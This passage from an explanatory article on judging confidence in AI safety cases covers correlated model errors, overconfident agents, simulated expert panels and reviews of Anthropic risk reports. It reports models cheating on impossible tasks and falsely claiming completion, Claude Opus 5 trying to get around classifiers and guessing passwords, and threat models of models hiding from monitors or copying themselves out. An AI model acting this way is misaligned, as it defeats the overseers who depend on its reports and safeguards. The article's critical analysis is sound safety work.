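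Agents can also write so much that reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of research has more possible connections to trace. Eventually, the arguments might rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

This is an argument, and the paper does not measure how human and AI safety research compare. It cites developers' own tests on programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished them in 29% of samples. These results show that agents produce misleading work under pressure, but reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily, and the argument concerns the errors they cannot catch.

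Unfamiliar mistakes could even be an advantage. If agents and people tend to make mistakes in different places, each can catch what the other misses, which is the reason for having a second leg in a safety argument. This depends on people understanding the agents' work well enough to find the mistakes. The point about training is harder to answer, because an agent that learns to satisfy its reviewers makes their review less informative.

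### Models that make the same mistake

Researchers can test one part of the argument by measuring how often different models are wrong together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

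| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An assembler who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than she expects. Shared mistakes also distort marking. When Kim and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, it scored models weaker than itself too highly, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

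The agreement in the last column is less surprising than it looks, because models give some wrong answers more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models the questions in ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other models' responses to estimate how likely each wrong answer was. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, with averages of around 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This figure is modest, but it excludes the agreement expected when models in general tend to give the same wrong answer. Those shared errors also matter to anyone combining models.

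Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to recognise models that fail differently. Comparing the meaning of two models' answers to open-ended questions did not help. A measure based on file compression worked better. It relies on the fact that two texts compress more tightly together if they share patterns. The average for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the pairs most similar by this measure to 0.086 among the least similar. They leave it to later work to test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a combined verdict.

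*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of shared mistakes weakening a majority vote. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because that model can be identified only after the answers are marked, and weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are unrelated. Still, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be wrong on only about 0.4% of questions.

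Forecasts are closer to the judgements in a safety case than exam questions are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

The figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two people independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 because both errors subtract the same outcomes. The direction of the models' errors is more informative. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average,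 so the mean of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

An assembler with a hundred reports may ask a model to summarise them, which adds another hand-off where uncertainty can be lost. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, "The drug helped 60% of the patients in the trial" might become "the drug helps patients" or a recommendation to prescribe it.

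Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained such a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across prompts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so in at most 20%. Running models at their least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

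Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' would have. Some of the broader wording may have been justified, since the researchers checked only whether it went beyond the original article. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so their percentages do not describe current models.

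A model can also start from text that is already too confident. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated the main results of papers in some fields as stronger when it read the abstracts than when it read the discussions. The test used one model and one publisher's journals. But many agents can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper, and in a safety case they may see only the first page of a producer's report.

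In the imaginary company, the AI agent that read the programmers' logs might report that 12% of the logs had gaps and that it found no attacks in the sessions with complete logs. A second agent could shorten this to "the model does not attack systems outside its tasks". The assembler would then have no reason to ask about the gaps.

### Confidence over a long task

Reading thousands of logs takes an agent many steps, and each step builds on the ones before. Even if the agent has the right confidence in every step, it can have the wrong confidence in the whole task, because the steps may be related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The actual chance is 50% if they need the same side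 of the coin and zero if they need opposite sides.

Lin and colleagues then measured how accurately real agents estimate their chances of success. At each step, the agent stated the probability that it would complete the task. Two models did simulated household chores with a limit of 50 steps, and two answered factual questions with a limit of six. Each gap in the table is the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

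| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 512 | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 416 | 32% | +30 | +83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 300 | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 300 | 72% | +25 | +61 |

All four models became more overconfident as the task went on. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps, and the other three models are fairly small, so the size of the effect in the best current agents is uncertain. The late gaps are large partly because runs that go well finish early, leaving mostly failing runs at the end. An agent could correct for this by lowering its estimate as the steps run out, but these agents did not lower theirs enough. On the chores, the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agents' own estimates.

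In the chores, early mistakes also led to later failure. In runs where the Qwen model made a mistake, the first one came about a third of the way through on average, and the model was 86% confident in that action. It got back to where it had been in about six in ten of these runs but completed the task in only one in ten, because undoing the damage had used up too many steps. An assembler who sees only the final report can't tell when the model went wrong, how confident it was, or whether it recovered.

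Multiplying an agent's stated confidences makes overconfidence worse. If an agent claims 95% confidence in each of four steps but is right 80% of the time, the product is 81%, while the true chance of getting all four right is about 41% if the steps are independent. The gap grows from 15 points for one step to 40 for all four. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found average errors of 16 to 20 points for single answers and 36 to 53 points for whole chains. Where they could separate the causes, overconfidence in the single answers had about ten times the effect of dependence between them. For a chain of steps that must all succeed, correcting the individual confidences may therefore be more urgent than modelling how the steps depend on each other. Dependence can matter far more with back-up evidence such as the ten papers.

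Other researchers are trying to pass uncertainty explicitly from step to step. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes two such methods. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at the steps that matter most. UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at the current step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. The intelligence agencies lost the inherited part when they based one judgement on another.

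### Panels of simulated experts

AI models can also supply the confidence figures. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts separately estimate a quantity and write down their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and specialists may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, therefore discusses using language models to supplement or replace human experts, though it rates human specialists' judgement as the most valid.

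Barrett and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 50 simulated experts, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date. They checked the method on 100 forecasting questions, then used it to estimate the probabilities of defeaters in their cyber-misuse case. The estimates ranged from 19% to 73%, with a spread of 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs. They see this reproducibility as an advantage over human panels.

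A reproducible estimate can still be wrong every time. Averaging removes only random error, so if a gap in the model's knowledge makes every simulated expert's estimate 15 points too low, ten runs can agree closely and all be about 15 points too low. If *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the average of *n* experts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

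*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If experts' answers have a correlation of 0.5, 50 experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and a thousand would provide hardly more. Giving each copy of a model a different imaginary career may lower the correlation, but every answer still comes from the same model.

Newer trials compare the estimates with known values. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used AI agents' published success rates on cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's rate and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' rates. Each expert answered once, without the later rounds of a full Delphi study. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' rates would have been off by 12 to 20. The correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98.

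The experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Their estimates also relied heavily on knowing which agents and tasks they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names, the correlation disappeared on two of the three sets of tasks and was weak on the third. Someone assembling a safety case usually has no list of similar defeaters with known probabilities to give the panel, so the panel's estimates could be considerably worse there.

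*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares simulated experts with human ones on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. They also varied less from one expert to another, which could mean real agreement or only a lack of diversity. The human experts thought the risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an AI model could do, but the simulated experts' figures implied that it sometimes fell, which is implausible. Someone assembling a safety case can look for contradictions like this even when nobody knows the true values.

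Simulated panels are useful beyond the estimates they produce because they can be rerun quickly. Lorenz and Fritz put questions from the same ransomware model to their own simulated panels and found a systematic gap between the panels' estimates and those of the human experts. They traced the gap to an ambiguous question by reading the simulated experts' written reasons. When they reworded the question and ran the panel again, the estimates were consistent. A human panel might have needed months to reconvene. This is a small piece of evidence that AI can help improve a risk assessment, in this case by leading to a clearer question.

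### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several lines of research but don't claim that any is ready for use. One is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with better predictions earning a higher score. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer connections to trace. Picking out the most important existing papers would also save reading, but reviewers would then have to rely on the agent's judgement of which ones are important.

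The weakness of this proposal is that its score measures how well the new studies reproduce the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If all ten papers rely on a false theory, the best-scoring studies will lead readers to the same false conclusion. The second agent may also predict the conclusions from its priors, particularly if it is a copy of the first. And if only conclusions are scored, omitting the qualifications would have little effect on the first agent's score. A better score would include predictions of the papers' raw counts, intervals and open defeaters. The condensed studies would also be more useful if some tested the assumptions the original papers shared.

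A second proposal is to test whether models can forecast related events, such as election results in different regions. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of losing in each of ten regions. If the results were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million, but an error that affects every poll could make it thousands of times higher. A tester could ask a model for this chance in many elections and compare its forecasts with the results. If the true chance were 2.5%, about 120 such elections would give a 95% chance of at least one loss in all ten regions, which would be enough to expose a model that assumes the results are independent. Good results would still leave open whether the model can do the same with safety research. Shared polling errors are well known, but the dangerous connections between research papers may be ones that nobody has thought of.

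The third proposal concerns *scalable oversight*, which includes methods for splitting a judgement that is too hard for people into parts they can check. In AI debate, for example, two models argue about an answer until a person can settle it by judging a single disputed step. This works best when the answer follows logically from the steps. In a safety assessment, the answer to each part is a probability, and existing methods have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

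This is difficult because it can require so many judgements. Describing every way in which ten papers could be right or wrong together takes 1,023 probabilities. If the papers are connected only through one shared theory, 21 are enough: the probability that the theory is true, and two for each paper, which are its probability of being right if the theory is true and if it is false. People could check 21 figures, and a Bayesian network of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend could combine them. An oversight method should therefore start by identifying what the papers have in common, and only then assess the confidence in each one. It would still miss any shared cause that neither the agents nor the reviewers had listed.

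Correcting a model's confidence against past results is a more modest remedy, and it has some experimental support. In the experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues fitted a formula to chains whose results they knew. The formula removed most of the error in the product of the agents' confidences, without any information about how the answers were related. Safety assessments have few known results to learn from, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with the solutions. This would measure how overconfident the agents are on questions that people eventually settled.

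## Checking an assembled safety case

An assessor cannot repeat all the work behind a finished safety case, but can check whether the top claim reflects the producers' doubts, mostly by comparing documents and redoing some arithmetic. Each of the six checks below is meant to detect a failure described earlier. Nobody has tested them together as a procedure, and a case that passes them all could still be wrong.

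| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Trace top-level statements back to the producers' own words. | "May" has become "does", or a condition has disappeared. |
| 2. List the assumptions, data, tools and models that several results share. | The case counts results as separate although one fault could spoil them all. |
| 3. Recompute the conclusion under the extreme assumptions about dependence. | The system passes at one extreme and fails at the other. |
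| 4. Find the inputs that move the conclusion most. | The most important input is a guess, or a terrible result hardly changes the conclusion. |
| 5. Account for every open defeater. | Nobody can name the person who resolved it or accepted it. |
| 6. Match the evidence to the version that the company will release. | The tests used another version, and nobody compared the two. |

### The checks on the coding assistant

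Suppose the imaginary company has done more testing. Its producers now report confidences of 0.98 for known attacks, 0.97 for new attacks and 0.99 for attacks outside the task, and the assembler is 0.99 confident in the sideclaim. She uses a conditional chain to get 0.96 for the top claim. The company requires 0.95, so the assistant seems ready for release. An assessor who took no part in the work now examines her case.

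The reviewer should trace statements in the summary to the reports they came from and compare the verbs, numbers and conditions. If the summary has "attackers" where the evaluation team wrote "skilled attackers with one hour per task", the claim is broader than its source. The reviewer should check every statement on which the verdict depends heavily, and a random sample of the others. If one statement in ten overstates its source, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

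Anthropic made a correction of this kind to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, the company clarified that its red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Following the trail can also reveal that a step is missing. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published cyber-risk template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument for why the evidence supports that claim.

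For the second check, the assessor draws a grid with a row for each result and a column for each assumption, dataset, tool and AI model used to produce any result. The scoring program's column is marked in two rows. The assessor should write "unknown" in a cell when nobody has asked the producer, because a blank looks the same as "not used".

The third check uses the Fréchet bounds. If no two of the doubts can be true together, confidence in the top claim is:

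1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.93

If the doubts overlap as much as possible, the figure is 0.97. The required 0.95 lies between the two extremes, so the decision depends on how the doubts are related. The assembler's 0.96 is possible, but she estimated the conditional figures behind it herself. The assessor should ask the producers for those figures, or report that the case has not established 0.95. If both extremes had been on the same side of 0.95, he could have left open how the doubts are related.

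He then asks a sceptical colleague for the lowest value she would defend for each input, and changes the inputs one at a time.

| Input | Stated confidence | Sceptic's value | Minimum for the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| New attacks | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Attacks outside the task | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Sideclaim | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The sideclaim that the subclaims cover every risk matters most because it rests on the assembler's judgement alone, whereas three producers tested the subclaims. Yet she gave it one of the two smallest doubts. The assessor should also set the confidence in each subclaim close to zero in turn. If confidence in the conclusion hardly changes, the calculation can hide a serious problem with a subclaim, as the averages did in Graydon and Holloway's tests.

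The fifth check is partly bookkeeping. If the producers' hand-offs list 14 open defeaters, and the case shows nine resolved and three accepted, two are unaccounted for. For each resolved defeater, the assessor needs to know who resolved it, when, and on what evidence. For each accepted one, the assessor needs to know who had the authority to accept it and why they thought the remaining risk was negligible. The assessor should also read some of the evidence directly, because two organisations signed off the Nimrod's open hazards without examining them properly.

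Finally, he compares the tested version with the one the company will release. A version includes the safeguards, tools and standing instructions as well as the model's weights. If the tests used an earlier version, somebody should have repeated a sample of them on the final one.

### A verdict based on sixteen answers

Developers' published assessments rarely contain enough numbers for all six checks, but METR's outside reviews show what some of these checks can reveal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research, for example by speeding up work on AI or weapons. It rated this risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be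 informative. The rating therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR reported more accurately that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some of them after the follow-up, and that one of the five gave no direct answer.

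The survey also could not support the description "very low", because the lowest answer it offered was "less than 50%". Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

Several features of the survey could have pushed the answers in one direction. Its key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so misreadings that implied a lower risk would have gone uncorrected. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. Colleagues who use the same model for similar work probably also share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 16 answers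 would be about as informative as two independent ones.

METR judged the parts of the argument separately. The table gives three of its judgements, and in each case METR found significant issues with the reasoning.

| Anthropic's claim | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields. | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now. | Uncertain |
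| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low. | Yes |

The uncertain claim functions as a sideclaim, since it connects the model's limited ability to the low risk. METR objected that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing for this, though METR thought it was probably right. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If models carried out and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast.

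METR accepted the final claim because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic seems to have reached a correct conclusion with an inadequate case. This matters for the next model because a company that relies on the same kind of survey before a release will not yet have months of public use as evidence.

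Anthropic's verdict and METR's agreement are only partly independent findings. METR used its own evidence, but it also received private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, and said this information lowered its estimate of the risk. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, although it removed nothing. METR wants to limit developers to redacting sensitive information in future.

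The review itself shows how easily a summary can leave out a doubt. METR wrote an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. In the updated summary, METR reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it explains in a footnote that this assumes the correction. Somebody who read only that summary would not learn about the missing answer. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version.

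Outside reviewers can also help readers by stating whether withheld information affects their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the redacted material would change those conclusions. METR also read an unredacted copy of an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

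### A verdict reached by comparison

Survey answers are one way to turn many results into a verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, relies largely on comparison with earlier models. It rates the model's alignment risk, meaning the risk of serious harm from a model's misaligned actions, as very low for three reasons:

- Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated very low.
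- It shows no new concerning alignment properties.
- Its observed ability to act covertly gives no reason for less confidence than in earlier models.

The summary at the front gives the verdict as "very low", but the full section says very low "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". That section refers to Fable 5's system card and to the April update on Mythos Preview. It also describes the monitoring during Opus 5's training as similar to that in the April update, where the red-teaming had covered only one key component. Anthropic gives all these references openly, but someone who read only the summary would not know about this limitation.

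Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks, cannot by itself show that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5. Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic correctly calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but if the errors are independent, Opus 5 could be anywhere from about five points below Mythos 5 to seven points above it. The true range may be narrower because the scores use many of the same benchmarks. The claim that Opus 5 is no more capable therefore needs other support. Some comes from a test of attacks on browser software, in which Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132.

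Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model could be 20% riskier than the last without anyone detecting the difference, the fifth successor could be about two and a half times as risky as the original. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claiming a system is "no worse than baseline" weakens the deductive basis of a safety case, particularly if nobody ever certified the baseline. An assessor should therefore ask when someone last assessed the risk without reference to an earlier model.

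Anthropic also collected direct evidence on Opus 5. Its monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, an intermediate version of the model tried to log back into a service by guessing common passwords. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no strategic evasion of oversight.

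Opus 5 showed elevated awareness that it was being evaluated, though less than some other recent models, and this could have caused errors in many of the behavioural tests at once. Anthropic responded by using real company code and realistic working environments in its alignment tests, and judged it unlikely that this awareness had significantly undermined the conclusions. An assessor could record this as a residual doubt that Anthropic knowingly accepted, and ask how much of the evidence would still hold if that judgement were wrong. The card also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Claude therefore belongs in the grid of shared models, because a reviewer closely related to the model under test may overlook the same things.

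In assessing whether Opus 5 could automate research, Anthropic gave most weight to the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work. It did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, but for competitive reasons it publishes these only in part. An outsider cannot recompute the conclusion or tell which input affects it most. This is a reason to give a reviewer private access, but it does not show that the conclusion is wrong.

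The assessment of biological weapons risk contains a clearer example of a sensitive input. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on automated tests, but Anthropic judged it less capable overall, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had to plan a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale, but it had also seen Opus 5 get stuck checking its own work in several other tasks.

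Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5 also affected its testing. The company used only automated tests for biological risk and left out trials with human experts. An assessor would want to know whether the protein experiment contributed to that decision, because the company would then have relied partly on three runs when deciding how much other evidence to collect.

Unless the card says otherwise, its tests used the final model with safeguards. For biological risk, Anthropic took the cautious approach of testing several versions, including one without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, and reporting the highest score on each test. The tests of AI research used an earlier version that Anthropic considers representative of the final model, so an assessor should ask what comparison supports that view.

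### When the earlier verdict changes

A verdict by comparison depends on the earlier verdict remaining valid. On 14 August, three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published a new risk report, which left out Opus 5 because its coverage ended on 15 July, before that model's release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The July card predates this change, so anyone who consults it after August needs to ask whether the incidents also affect Opus 5, because its rating was based on those of its predecessors.

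The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Somebody also had to confirm that the safeguards described in the case were working throughout, because confirming which model the company tested would not have exposed this gap.

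The August report divides misalignment risk into eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It supports its verdict with numbered claims, which makes the connections between them easier to trace. Several rest on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed. It also argues that it would probably catch a misaligned model before the model caused a catastrophe. Both arguments become much weaker if a model can hide its behaviour.

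Some invented numbers show why an assessor should not estimate the two risks separately and multiply them. Let there be a 10% chance that a model can hide from monitoring. If it can, it has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and the company would certainly fail to catch it. If it cannot, the figures are 3% and 5%. Averaged over both situations, the chance of misalignment is 4.7% and the chance of failing to catch it is 14.5%, which multiply to about 0.7%. The correct figure is:

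0.10 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

This is three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the situation in which the model can hide. The example shows which premise an outside reviewer should test first, and Anthropic has made that easier by stating the premise as a separate claim. The example does not show that Anthropic's verdict is too low, because Anthropic rates these risks in words, not numbers.

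### What practitioners use

Formal methods for assessing confidence have existed for decades. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), a University of Victoria dissertation, notes that little is known about how far practitioners have adopted them. Diemert interviewed people who work with assurance cases and drew up requirements for a method they could use. The method should be understandable, give results that are easy to interpret, reduce subjectivity, show people when to stop, and take no more effort than necessary.

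Diemert's own method, Certus, lets an assessor write "very high belief" instead of choosing a number such as 0.97. The assessor then uses a small programming language to describe how belief moves up the argument. A judgement can depend on whether some evidence is available or on a measurement from the system in use, so the result changes when conditions change. This would help with results that stop being valid after a system changes. Diemert tested whether the method was stable, sensitive to changes, expressive enough for real arguments and practical for large ones, and applied it in a case study. A method could have all these properties and still produce too much confidence, so its accuracy still needs a separate test.

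Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer reusable templates for building the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases. They do this partly because organisations use the same words differently. For example, "robustness claim" may mean different things to different teams. They illustrate the approach with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. They also propose three connected tools: a builder that would bring in test results and update the case, a validator that would let regulators check its completeness and consistency, and a registry that would store the approved versions.

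These tools could do much of the bookkeeping in the fifth and sixth checks. They would be especially useful to customers of AI companies, who may have no control over when a supplier updates the underlying model. But confirming that a sideclaim is present does not confirm that it is true. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what the developer already believes. They cite Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. A template helps developers organise that evidence, but it also makes it easier to produce a tidy case that lacks it.

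### Comparing confidence with outcomes

The most direct way to test a confidence method would be to record how confident assessors were in many claims and later find out how many of the claims were true. Graydon and Holloway found two trials, but neither did this. Strigini has called for studies of past safety claims, which would come closer.

Such a study would need many claims. If assessors are 99% confident in each of 200 claims, about two should turn out false. If they are right only 95% of the time, about ten will, a difference large enough to show up in most samples of this size. With 20 claims, the expected numbers of false claims would be 0.2 and 1, so a sample with none would be unsurprising either way.

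Finding out which claims were false is harder. A claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe can be wrong for years without visible harm, and a company may add safeguards because of the case, which changes the outcome. Researchers could learn more quickly from the subclaims, by checking later whether a classifier ran without interruption, whether a monitor caught a new kind of attack within a day, or whether an early version performed like the final one. Assessors who are often overconfident about simple claims deserve less trust on difficult ones, though good results on simple claims would not prove that they judge catastrophic risks well.

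A registry like the one Lee and colleagues propose could preserve the original confidence figures, so that nobody could adjust them after learning the result. Developers could also start with their own records. Anthropic, for example, had to revise a published rating because of the classifier gap. A list of all such revisions, together with the ratings that held up, would provide some of the missing data.
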